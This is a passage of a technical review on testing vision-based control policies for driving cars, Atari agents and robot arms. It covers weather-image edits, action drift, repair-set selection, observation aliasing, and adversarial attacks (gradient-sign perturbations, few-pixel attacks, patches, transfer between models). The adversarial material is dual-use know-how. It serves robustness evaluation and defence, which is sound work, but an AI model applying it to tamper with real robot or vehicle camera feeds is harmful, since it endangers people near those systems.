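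DeepRoad instead learns what snow and rain look like. It uses UNIT, an image-translation method with an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. The encoder for sunny images turns a frame into a list of numbers meant to represent the scene without the weather, and the generator for snow turns those numbers into a snowy picture. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and training the generators to produce pictures that these networks classify as real makes the results more realistic. Training also penalises differences between a frame and the result of converting it to snow and back, which makes the generators less likely to alter the road. The snow and rain examples were 1,000 frames each from YouTube videos, and the method doesn't need footage of the same road in two kinds of weather.

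None of this guarantees that the correct steering angle stays the same. A generator could straighten a bend or paint over the only visible lane marking. Zhang and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and they don't report checking how many flagged pairs were real faults. The thousands of inconsistent behaviours they found are therefore best read as changes in action, not as confirmed faults.

One network, Autumn, had the same number of changed actions in generated rain at every tolerance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it doesn't use driving history. But Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent motion between images. If the generator draws rain on each frame separately, it may add motion that no real camera would record, and Autumn may be responding to that motion.

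As a control, the tester could convert sunny frames to rain and back to sunny, then give them to the policy. The original and converted frames both show sunny weather, so a changed action would point to traces left by the generator.

More recent work uses general-purpose image generators. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) edited frames with Stable Diffusion XL, which creates and alters pictures from a text description. They made versions with a slightly different background, snow, or a narrower lane, and treated a large change in a DAVE-2 network's output as a warning of a crash. The data came from crashes in Udacity's driving simulator.

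The snow edits gave warning of 141 of 196 crashes, compared with 44 for DeepRoad. Their reported precision, the share of warnings that came before a real crash, was 66%, compared with 15% for DeepRoad. The two precision figures are not comparable because the snow edits were tested on 480 cases without a crash and DeepRoad on 3,901. The snow edits gave false alarms in 15% of their crash-free cases. At that rate, 3,901 such cases would produce about 585 false alarms and lower the precision to 19%. DeepRoad's false-alarm rate was 6%, so the snow edits seem to find more crashes partly by raising more alarms.

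The narrower lane is also a doubtful edit. If the generator moves only one edge of the lane, the centre moves too, and a good driver would follow it. Better image quality does not solve this problem, because the edited image still shows a slightly different road.

Image generators can also produce entire traffic scenes, an approach that *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers at length. A new scene can reveal dangerous driving, but it has no original to compare with, so the tester needs another way to judge the policy's action.

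### Robot arms

A tester can compare a robot arm's whole movements as well as its single actions. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five VLA models on two simulated robots and four tasks, such as picking up an object or placing it in a container. They took 1,864 successful runs and repeated each one five times, with a different change each time, which gave 9,320 pairs.

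Three of the changes should leave the movement alone: replacing a verb in the instruction with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object, and changing the brightness of the light. The other two, negating the instruction and moving the target, should alter it. For a target moved by Δp, the relation is

α‖Δp‖ ≤ d_F ≤ β‖Δp‖

where d_F is the distance between the two paths of the gripper. The lower limit catches a robot that ignores the move, and the upper limit catches one that overreacts. Valle and colleagues use the Fréchet distance, which comes from imagining two points that travel along the two paths without turning back. It is the smallest separation they can keep to for the whole journey. A robot that reaches the right cup after a wide detour therefore scores a large distance even though it finishes in the right place.

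Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres because these were roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. At these tolerances, 77%, 48% and 25% of pairs violated their relation. These totals largely follow from the choice of tolerances, so they don't measure how often VLA models behave badly. Comparing the types of image change is more informative. At 0.3 metres, adding an object produced the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Changing the brightness usually had a milder effect.

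Even this comparison needs some caution, because the added object stood only 10 centimetres from the target, and a robot might reasonably take a different path to keep clear of it. Chance may also account for some of the distance between two paths, since the researchers fixed the random seed for the starting scene but do not mention fixing the noise that some of these models use to generate actions.

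They also ran the usual check of whether the robot completed its task. At 0.2 metres, 2,519 pairs failed both tests, 1,991 violated only the relation and 1,776 failed only the task check. A robot can fail its task without changing its path much, for example by closing its gripper a centimetre too soon. It can also complete the task after a detour, a collision or an unsteady grasp, and experts who reviewed a sample of videos for Valle and colleagues found all three. The relations are also easier to reuse than task checks, which must define success for each instruction. *MANGO* (2026) proposes to generate task checks automatically.

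### Action drift and failed runs

Counting changed actions is most useful if the count helps predict failure. D'urso and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, tested whether it does as part of a method they call counterfactual nuisance behaviour cloning (CFNBC). They used two policies that had learned by imitation to predict action chunks. One is the two-armed policy that hands over a cube, and the other stacks a green cube on a yellow one.

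The researchers altered four things: the colours and textures of the table and background, the lighting and shadows, the distance of irrelevant blue objects from the target, and the surface under the cubes, for instance by adding a grey cloth. Each had four levels of severity, giving 16 conditions, and six combinations brought the total to 22. They ran each policy 100 times per condition.

| Condition | Handing over a cube | Stacking cubes |
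|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 96% | 90% |
| Table and background | 9% | 71% |
| Lighting and shadows | 44% | 57% |
| Irrelevant objects | 33% | 0% |
| Surface under the cubes | 22% | 41% |
| Combinations | 39% | 3% |
| Average of all 22 | 30% | 32% |

The averages are nearly equal, but the policies have different weaknesses. New colours ruin the handover but do much less harm to stacking, while irrelevant objects prevent stacking completely. The changes that are difficult for one policy may therefore not be the ones that are difficult for another.

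The effects also don't simply add up. The handover policy did better under the combinations than under new colours alone, although five of the six combinations include new colours. Even if the sixth had succeeded every time, the other five would still average 27% success. One change sometimes seems to offset another, so testing each change separately may not show how a policy performs under several at once.

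D'urso and colleagues measured action drift by replaying the original demonstrations with altered images and recording how far the policy's actions moved. This gave 44,000 samples for the handover and 26,125 for stacking. The computation took about 15 minutes on one graphics card and required no new rollouts. They then ranked the conditions by average drift and by failure rate. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, was 0.88 for the handover and 0.95 for stacking. If the calculation included all 22 conditions and there were no ties, a condition's two ranks typically differed by about three places for the handover and two for stacking.

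The correlation is good evidence that drift can show which visual changes deserve attention first. It is much weaker evidence about any single pair, because it is between averages over many frames. D'urso and colleagues note that a robot may recover from a large drift and may fail later in the run after a small one. The result comes from only two policies of the same design, both tested in simulation.

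### Choosing examples for repair

Altered images can also serve as training data. If the change is task-preserving, the expert's original action is still correct, so nobody has to record a new one. Tian and colleagues had already retrained Epoch with randomly chosen foggy and rainy images, which reduced its average squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. D'urso and colleagues asked whether a small, well-chosen set would do better.

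The obvious choice is the examples with the highest drift, but these may all show the same weakness. CFNBC therefore looks for a set R, of limited size, that covers as many kinds of response as possible. It describes how the actions changed in each example i by a list of statistics r_i, and then tries to maximise

Σ_i w_i max_(j∈R) A(r_i, r_j)

The affinity A is close to 1 when two examples change the policy's actions in similar ways and close to 0 when they don't. The weight w_i can increase with drift.

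Suppose the gripper opens too early in three examples, with weights 5, 4 and 4, and the arm veers left in a fourth, with weight 3. The affinity is 1 between examples of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The two examples with the highest weights both involve the gripper, and together they score 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. Replacing one of them with the veering-arm example raises the score to 16. CFNBC builds its set by repeatedly adding the example that raises the score most. Each example is a stretch of a demonstration, not a single frame.

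D'urso and colleagues then trained the original policies further on a mix of the familiar demonstrations and the chosen examples. The table gives success rates averaged over three training seeds. The last column covers new variants used in neither selection nor training.

| Task | Examples added | The 22 conditions | New variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | None | 30% | 2% |
| Handover | 20 at random | 56% | 11% |
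| Handover | 20 with highest drift | 74% | 32% |
| Handover | 20 chosen by CFNBC | 96% | 57% |
| Handover | 500 at random | 100% | 90% |
| Stacking | None | 32% | 4% |
| Stacking | 30 at random | 60% | 42% |
| Stacking | 30 with highest drift | 63% | 44% |
| Stacking | 30 chosen by CFNBC | 76% | 48% |
| Stacking | 500 at random | 89% | 57% |

On the 22 conditions, the chosen examples beat the same number of random ones by 40 percentage points for the handover and 16 for stacking. Performance in the familiar setting hardly changed. Variety in appearance was not enough, since spreading the random examples evenly over the four kinds of change reached only 63% for stacking. Using just one kind was worse in one respect, because it always left at least one condition in which stacking never succeeded.

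Random choice still gave the best results with 500 examples, so careful selection matters mainly when examples are hard to collect. They often are on a real robot, where someone may have to rearrange the scene and record a new demonstration. But D'urso and colleagues have not tried the method on hardware, and with only three seeds, they do not claim statistical significance.

### Changes missing from the set

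The new variants had different colours, shadow angles, and shapes and positions of irrelevant objects. On these, the repaired handover policy's success rate fell from 96% to 57%, and the repaired stacking policy's fell from 76% to 48%. For stacking, the advantage over random choice shrank to 6 points, and the worst new variant had a success rate of 2%. A policy can therefore seem almost fully repaired on the conditions used to repair it and still fail under new ones, such as a tablecloth in another colour.

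D'urso and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find or repair a weakness that none of the candidate images reveals. Even their new variants belonged to the same four kinds of change. None showed a moved camera, for example, so the results provide little evidence of how the repaired policies would handle one. A stricter test would leave one kind of change out of the repair process and use it only for evaluation.

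The test is also limited to the situations in the recorded frames. Expert recordings rarely show a car drifting out of its lane or a gripper that has just missed the cube, and altering the light or the background does not add these situations. To examine them, a tester needs frames from the policy's own runs, including failed ones.

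## Searching for the smallest change that alters the action

The edits in the previous section imitate real conditions, such as rain or poor light. A tester can also compute an edit from the policy itself, by searching for the smallest image change that alters the action, or for the change of a given size that alters it most. The resulting edit, called a worst-case perturbation, exposes weaknesses that random noise of the same size almost never reveals.

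### Why random noise misses weaknesses

A simple linear model shows the difference. Suppose a policy computes an output by multiplying each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adding up the results. The input is a stack of four 84 by 84 frames, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The tester may change each input value by at most 1/255, or one grey level.

To raise the output as much as possible, the tester increases every value with a positive weight and decreases every value with a negative one. All the contributions then point the same way:

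28,224 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.11

If the tester instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√28,224 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 168 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0066

The random change moves the output 168 times less, although both edits change every value by exactly one grey level.

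Whether the action changes depends on the action margin, which is how far the chosen action's score exceeds the next best score. Suppose the output above is this margin and equals 0.5. The aligned change removes it by altering each value by less than half a grey level. Random changes of a full grey level per value would need to add up to 76 times their typical total, so even millions of attempts would almost certainly fail.

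The factor of 168 is the largest possible for this input. For unequal weights, the ratio is Σ|w_i| / √(Σ w_i²), which is at most the square root of the number of values with nonzero weight. If the output depends on only 100 values, a directed change is at most ten times as effective. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio can reach 388.

In *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) treat random noise as a special type of adversarial attack because both expose sensitivity to particular inputs. But random noise is a weaker test. A policy can pass thousands of random trials and still fail under an adversarial change well within the same size limit.

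### Computing the change

A neural network isn't linear, but Huang and colleagues note that networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. Within such a region, the gradient does the job of the weights, since it gives the effect of a small increase in each input value. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's signs:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇_x J(x, a*))

Here ε is the largest change allowed to each value in the image, and a* is the policy's most probable action on the original image. The loss J(x, a*) is −log π(a*|x), where π(a*|x) is the probability the policy gives to a*, so raising the loss makes a* less likely. The method needs only one gradient calculation. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

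A DQN takes its highest-scoring action, and a tiny image change usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient of the choice is zero. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities when they compute the image change. The policy still plays by taking the highest-scoring action.

The tester can also leave the size of the change open and look for the closest image with a different action:

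minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to argmax_a Q(x′, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(x, a)

In the linear example, the smallest change can be calculated exactly. If distance is the largest change to any pixel value, the minimum is the margin divided by Σ|w_i|, or about 0.0018. For Euclidean distance, it is the margin divided by √(Σ w_i²), or about 0.30. By comparison, moving the ball ten pixels in the earlier example frame changed the image by 2.3. For a real network, the search may miss a closer image, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum.

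Neither method checks whether the new action is worse. If the policy's original action was a mistake, the new one may be better.

### The Atari studies of 2017 and 2019

Huang and colleagues tested the gradient-sign method on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN and two algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten plays of the game.

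A limit of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, often cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable. For the same nominal ε, concentrating the change in a few pixels did the most damage. The input has 28,224 values, so the total budget at ε = 0.001 is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. A change of this kind produced the fake ball in Pong.

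Changes computed on one policy also worked on others for the same game, a property called transfer. They harmed a separately trained policy less than the original, and even less if a different algorithm had trained it, but scores in most games still fell considerably. An attacker may therefore be able to compute the changes on a substitute, without access to the target policy.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared the same method with random noise on an A3C policy for Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of up to 0.05 did serious damage. The method's computed changes succeeded at a limit of 0.001. A gap of this size is not surprising, since their frames were 42 by 42 pixels, for which the linear model allows a ratio of at most 42. The comparison is slightly uneven because they drew the noise between zero and its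 maximum, which also makes the whole image brighter.

They also mapped the policy's actions around a single frame, varying it along the computed direction and a random perpendicular direction. Even after they merged actions with the same effect, the map had many small regions of different actions rather than a few large ones. The map covers only one frame, but it suggests that the computed change was not the only one that would alter the action.

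Timing also affects the damage. Kos and Song found that the policy still performed fairly well when they altered every tenth frame, about 125 per game, but did much worse when they altered about 120 frames in which it predicted a high reward.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for the fewest pixels and frames an attack needs. They tested policies from four training algorithms on six Atari games, using only the policies' outputs, not their gradients. Their search tried changes to a few pixels, kept the most effective ones, then recombined and varied them. It stopped once another action became more probable than the original.

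In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, altering one pixel per selected frame cut the scores of all four policies by more than half. In Qbert, altering two pixels reduced a DQN policy's score from about 10,000 to zero. Altering four pixels defeated most policies almost completely.

The researchers chose frames in which the policy strongly preferred one action, assuming that these matter most. In Pong, the ball is usually near the paddle in such frames. In Breakout, an unaltered game played by the DQN policy lasted about 535 frames, but altering one pixel in about six frames per game reduced the average score from 224 to 13.7.

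These six frames were chosen deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that a policy with errors in 1% of frames will usually fail. A single pixel can also change a lot in brightness. The ball in Breakout is only about a pixel wide at this resolution, so a bright pixel in the wrong place could look like a second ball, much like the fake one in Pong.

### Everyday changes compared with computed ones

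An everyday change can also move many contributions in the same direction. In the linear example, suppose 55% of the weights are positive and 45% negative. Brightening every value by one grey level then raises the output by 0.11, which is a tenth of the worst case but 17 times the typical effect of random signs. Brightening by 20 grey levels raises it by 2.2. A change in brightness can therefore seriously disrupt the policy even if nobody computed that change from the policy.

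Korkmaz investigated how often this happens in Atari games. She defined a high-sensitivity direction as a rule ξ that makes a small visible change but greatly reduces the policy's reward. For a policy π, the rule must satisfy two conditions:

d(s, s + ξ(s, π)) ≤ ε for every image s

R(π with altered images) < δ R(π with original images)

Here d is the perceptual distance LPIPS and R is the expected total reward. The tester chooses the limits ε and δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, the policy must lose more than 90% of its reward. A fixed high-sensitivity direction may depend on the image but not on the policy, and must work for every policy in a given set. A rule such as "shift the image right by one pixel" could qualify.

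For the computed changes, Korkmaz used the minimum-distance method. For the everyday ones, she changed brightness and contrast, blurred, rotated or shifted the image, tilted its perspective, or added compression artefacts. She measured the damage as

impact = (normal score − altered score) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

If a Pong policy normally wins by 21 points and now loses by 20.8, its impact is 41.8/42, or 0.995. The table gives the impact for each game, averaged over ten runs, with the perceptual distance in brackets.

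| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 0.98 (0.066) | 0.45 (0.262) | 1.00 (0.613) | 0.93 (0.271) | 0.57 (0.134) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 (0.031) | 0.91 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.219) | 0.95 (0.215) | 0.66 (0.105) |
| Blur | 0.98 (0.167) | 0.64 (0.071) | 1.00 (0.035) | 0.95 (0.144) | 0.59 (0.201) |
| Rotation | 1.00 (0.052) | 0.64 (0.028) | 0.99 (0.102) | 0.94 (0.042) | 0.58 (0.102) |
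| Shift | 0.99 (0.049) | 0.87 (0.065) | 1.00 (0.246) | 0.94 (0.095) | 0.62 (0.117) |
| Compression | 0.98 (0.024) | 0.88 (0.133) | 0.96 (0.251) | 0.80 (0.225) | 0.58 (0.159) |
| Perspective | 1.00 (0.040) | 0.87 (0.012) | 1.00 (0.014) | 0.97 (0.042) | 0.62 (0.044) |

Shifting the JamesBond image by a single pixel had an impact of 0.87, nearly twice that of the computed change. Across all five games, the everyday change had both a higher impact and a smaller perceptual distance in 22 of the 30 comparisons. Many of the differences in impact are too small to mean much, particularly in TimePilot, where the standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.27. The TimePilot impact for rotation looks like an error. The policy scored slightly lower under rotation than under the brightness change, so the impact should be about 0.67 rather than 0.58.

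The results show that small geometric changes can ruin these policies' performance, but the comparison favours the everyday changes because Korkmaz set their strength separately for each game. The shift was one or two pixels in each direction used, the rotation ranged from 1.4 to 5 degrees, and the brightness settings varied widely. Choosing an effective strength is itself a small search, so the table doesn't show what a typical rotation or change of light would do.

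Some of the changes are also large. For brightness and contrast, the new pixel value is αs + β, where s is the old one. In Riverraid, α was 2.4 and β was −275. On a scale from 0 to 255, assuming values outside it are cut off, this turns every pixel darker than about 115 black. A person would notice, and dark objects might vanish, so the correct action may sometimes change.

Finally, the minimum-distance method looks for the nearest image that changes the action, not the one that reduces the score most. The new action may be almost as good as the original. The everyday changes therefore reduced the score more than this method's changes did, but not necessarily more than the worst-case changes would.

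### Whether adversarial training makes policies worse

Adversarial training teaches a policy to choose the same action despite small worst-case changes to the image. Korkmaz tested two such methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, and concluded that they made policies less robust to everyday changes than ordinary training did. The evidence for this conclusion is mixed.

Her direct comparison covers only BankHeist and Pong. Most of the changes had an impact close to 1 on all the policies, so they can't show which policy is more robust. Where the policies clearly differed, the adversarially trained ones tended to be more robust. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary policy but only 0.003 on the SA-DDQN one. In Pong, its impact was 1.00 on the ordinary policy, 0.90 with RADIAL and 0.81 with SA-DDQN.

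The main evidence for the claim is a further test in which Korkmaz varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Ordinary policies tolerated a wider range than adversarially trained ones. In one example, raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 grey levels had almost no effect on the ordinary policy but made the adversarially trained one fail almost completely. This is a serious weakness because a rise of a few grey levels is barely visible. The test is good evidence that adversarial training can make a policy more sensitive to some everyday changes, but not that it does so in general.

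The original claims for these methods were narrower. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced RADIAL and states that it covers only changes within a mathematical size limit, leaving brightness and contrast to future work. Within such limits, adversarial training can help a great deal. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) tested three Pong policies with projected gradient descent. SA-DQN is closely related to the SA-DDQN method that Korkmaz tested, and CAR-DQN is the paper's own method. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

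| Policy | Unaltered | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | −21.0 |

SA-DQN plays perfectly when pixels change by up to one grey level but collapses at three, so its protection ends soon after the limit. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that CAR-DQN's scores on unaltered images and under attack rose together during training on four games. This is evidence that improving worst-case robustness doesn't have to worsen normal play, but it doesn't settle Korkmaz's claim, which is about everyday changes.

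Korkmaz wrote or co-wrote two later papers on the subject, *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but they are not independent replications. The main outside response is *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), who credit Korkmaz as the only earlier researcher to identify the problem with pixel limits in reinforcement learning. But they argue that newer defences, which reconstruct a clean image before the policy acts, can remove some of her changes, and that people would notice others, such as a rotation, which visibly alters the layout of the screen. This criticism concerns how well the changes would work as attacks. No one seems to have independently tested whether ordinary policies cope better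 with everyday changes than adversarially trained ones.

Sun and colleagues' own method alters the content of the scene. In one driving example, it removes a pedestrian from the image, and the car drives on instead of braking. Across several environments, such changes reduced the total reward by more than half. The altered images look realistic, but a person who saw the road without the pedestrian would also drive on. The method therefore shows that tampering with the camera feed is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the policy acts inconsistently on near-identical images.

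### Robot policies in 2026

Searches of this kind also work on current robot policies. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tested world-action models, which predict future observations as well as actions. Small computed changes to the camera images reduced one model's success rate on simulated tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%. Random changes of the same size did less harm. Changes computed on one model also worked well on related models.

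Li and colleagues found image changes that altered the action substantially while leaving the model's predicted future close to the original. A safety check based only on the predicted future could therefore miss such failures. The tests assume that someone can replace the image between the camera and the policy, and Li and colleagues do not claim that a physical pattern in front of the camera would have the same effect.

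The strength of the search can change the conclusion. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested OpenVLA on simulated tasks with changes of up to 8/255 per value, using 60 runs per condition. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

| Task | One gradient step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | −35 | −45 |
| Close a drawer | −5 | −20 |
| Move one object near another | +6.7 | −20 |
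| Pick up a can | +28 | +33 |

With a single step, the policy seemed to handle the third task, but ten steps revealed a clear weakness. The can is an odd case because OpenVLA succeeded in only 10% of runs on the original images, so the computed changes pushed it away from a motion that usually failed.

Other researchers place a computed patch in the camera image. The patch is visible, so the two images may not be near-identical, but a patch is easier to imagine in the physical world. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), seven patch methods left a VLA policy with a success rate of 0 to 10% on four sets of simulated tasks. A system that detects the attack and intervenes raised the rate to between 42 and 75%.

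However, vulnerability varies greatly even between models that can do the same tasks, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to three world-action models. A patch covering about 5% of the main view cut the worst-affected model's success rate from 92.4% to zero. The other two models' rates fell only from 92.4% to 87.2% and from 96.8% to 89.2%. In a separate test, a physical robot failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks.

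A patch may also do harm simply by covering something. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) separates this effect from that of the optimised pattern by comparing optimised patches with matched unoptimised ones. Without such a control, a tester can't tell whether the policy has an unusual weakness or failed only because the patch hid information it needed.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

A successful search proves that altering an image by no more than a certain distance can change the policy's action. Anyone can confirm this by running the policy on the original and altered images. If the correct action is the same for both, the policy has a fault, however unlikely the altered image is. A failed search proves much less, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. Worst-case results for two policies are therefore comparable only if the tester searched equally hard on both.

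The search can't show how often a policy will fail in ordinary use. Camera noise and changing light aren't chosen to alter the action, and in the linear example a random change of one grey level almost never does. Large everyday disturbances can still cause severe failures. *StableVLA* (2026) tested policies under increasing levels of noise and blur. Heavy noise reduced one policy's success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 80% to zero, while another policy still succeeded in 68% of runs under the same type and level of noise.

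*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) covers a broader range of everyday faults, including blocked views, errors in the robot's measured position and delayed actions. Seven VLA models kept 50% to 65% of their normal success rate. They did worst when something blocked the view, keeping 33% on average, but kept 78% when the scene contained an irrelevant object. These losses are serious but much smaller than the near-total failures that computed patches can cause. Comparing losses across faults also shows which problems to fix first, which a worst-case score does not.

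The importance of a worst-case result depends mainly on whether anyone could cause it. If an outsider can alter the camera feed or put a printed pattern where the robot will see it, the worst case is a realistic threat, and keeping the policy secret offers only limited protection because attacks can transfer between policies. If nobody can do either, a robot that fails when someone dims the lights is a more urgent problem than one that fails only under a computed change of 8/255.

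## Finding similar states that receive different actions

The tests described so far alter an image and check whether the action changes. A tester can also search unaltered images for similar situations that receive different actions. Recordings of a robot or car may contain many such situations, and in a simulator the tester can step from one state to its neighbours.

### Searching recorded frames

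The tester first passes every recorded frame through a vision network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two frames i and j with embeddings e_i and e_j are close if their cosine distance is small:

d(i, j) = 1 − (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖)

For each frame, the tester then finds the k nearest neighbours, often five. Without a filter, most of these come from the same moment, because video frames a fraction of a second apart look almost identical. Their actions are also much the same. If each frame comes with a chunk of the next 50 actions, two chunks that start ten steps apart share 40 steps. The tester therefore excludes neighbours from the same recording that are close in time.

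The remaining neighbours N(i) give each frame a score:

score(i) = (1/k) Σ_(j∈N(i)) D(A_i, A_j)

A_i is the action or chunk that follows frame i, and D measures the difference between two of them on a common scale, as action drift does. A high score means that frames resembling frame i lead to different actions. The tester sorts the frames by score and inspects the highest-scoring ones by eye, because even a frame that resembles nothing else in the log has five nearest neighbours.

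*Aliased frames, mined* (2026), an unreviewed project note, describes a complete run of this search on 17,204 frames from hundreds of small robot datasets. The search used the tested policy's own vision network to find five neighbours for each frame within the same dataset, excluding frames from the same recording less than about 50 steps away. One of the highest-ranked pairs consisted of two frames from a single recording, 177 frames apart. In the first frame, the arm is lowering a cylinder into a box. In the second, it has finished and is drawing back. The images are nearly the same, but the actions that follow differ by 1.8 standard deviations.

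The search compared only images, so a tester should also check that the robot's joint positions match before treating two frames as the same input.

### The policy's actions and the demonstrator's

A log of demonstrations records the demonstrator's actions, so to examine the policy, the tester runs it on every frame and recalculates each pair's score with the policy's actions. Comparing the two scores shows whether the inconsistency is in the demonstrations, the policy, or both.

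| | Demonstrator acts alike | Demonstrator acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Policy acts alike | Nothing to examine | The policy may be missing a real difference |
| Policy acts differently | Probable inconsistent action | Missing information, inconsistent data or a real difference |

The pairs in the lower left are the best ones to investigate because the demonstrator did nearly the same thing both times. This is some evidence that the correct action is the same in both states, but the tester still has to confirm it.

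The demonstrator may have acted differently because a single image doesn't show what to do, as with the cylinder. They may also have taken two equally good routes, worked at different speeds or made a mistake. In another pair from the project note, the demonstrator is reaching for a plum in both frames, but the actions differ by 1.7 standard deviations, which could be a difference in timing or style. A policy that learns from such data may act differently on similar images because it has copied the demonstrations well.

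The note also shows why a high score alone is weak evidence that information is missing. Prediction error was 29% larger on the highest-scoring tenth of frames than on the rest. But the error from copying the robot's current position was 31% larger on the same frames, so they may just involve more movement. Giving the policy a written description of the current step reduced its error, but no more on the high-scoring frames than elsewhere. Either most of those frames were not ambiguous or the policy did not use the description to resolve the ambiguity.

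### Observation aliasing

Observation aliasing occurs when two moments look alike but call for different actions. Suppose a robot must carry a phone from a stand to a pad, or from the pad to the stand. Once the arm is holding the phone in mid-air, the image no longer shows where the phone came from. If half the demonstrations go each way, a policy that predicts the average action will head for a point between the stand and the pad. A policy that samples from the demonstrated actions will head for one or the other, but will choose the wrong one half the time.

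Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, give a formal definition for policies that learn by imitation. Let O be the current observation, H the history of observations and actions up to and including O, and A the expert's action. Aliasing that history can resolve exists when

P(A | H) ≠ P(A | O)

for a set of histories that occurs with positive probability. In the phone example, the probability of going left is 0.5 given the image alone, but 0 or 1 given the history.

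This condition excludes states that look alike and need the same action. It also excludes cases where the expert relied on information missing from the recording, such as a spoken request, unless that information can be inferred from the history.

Their main result concerns policies that generate actions by removing noise step by step, known as diffusion policies. Let L*(O) be the lowest training loss that any such policy could reach from the current observation, and L*(H) the lowest it could reach from the history. Then L*(H) is never higher than L*(O), and

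L*(H) < L*(O) exactly when I(A; H | O) > 0

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the history adds about the expert's action once the current observation is known. It is one bit in the phone example. L*(O) is the best that any policy without memory could achieve, so neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor a larger network can remove the gap.

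Guan and colleagues point out that this is a statement about ideal training loss and doesn't guarantee better learning from limited data or more successful rollouts. In their experiments on six long simulated tasks, extending the history from ten steps to all of it raised success from 53% to 71% with Mamba as the history encoder, but with a transformer, success went from 68% to 66%.

Giving a policy more history can still help a lot when a task depends on memory. In one test on a real robot, the arm had to tap a target three times and then return. The view before each tap is nearly identical, so a policy with a short memory loses count. A comparison policy succeeded in 15% of 20 trials, and the policy with full history in 85%. Both policies used three-dimensional point clouds rather than ordinary images. They also differed in design, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

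### Measuring how ambiguous a task is

In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a nearest-neighbour search to confirm that a task was ambiguous. They built AliasBench, a set of twelve simulated tasks in which, at some point, the current image is not enough to choose the next action. In one, the robot moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and back, so the bread in the gripper could be going to either.

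In the stretches marked as ambiguous, an average of 49.7% of each frame's five nearest neighbours had a different correct continuation. With a second vision network, the figure was 51.3%. If a task has two equally common continuations, neighbours picked at random would also give about 50%, so the embeddings carried very little information about which one was right. These tasks are ambiguous by design, though, so the figures don't show how common aliasing is in ordinary robot work.

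They then trained policies with different amounts of history.

| Images the policy receives | Success on AliasBench |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.0% |
| Current frame and the last four | 10.4% |
| Current frame and four spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA, with a compact summary of the last 16 | 45.8% |

The last four frames hardly help, presumably because they cover little more than a tenth of a second and look much like the current frame. MemoryVLA, a policy with a different kind of memory, reached only 14.9%. It saves space by averaging neighbouring memories that look alike, and Lian and colleagues suggest that this may blend moments that require different actions.

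However, adding history lowered success from 83.0% to 70.8% in another simulated task, putting a spoon on a towel. The current image already contains most of what the policy needs for this task, and the extra frames may have drawn attention away from the thin spoon.

Aliasing can also make a policy change its mind partway through a run. Suppose M continuations seem equally likely and the policy samples one independently for each new chunk. The chance that two successive chunks follow different continuations is

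P(switch) = 1 − 1/M

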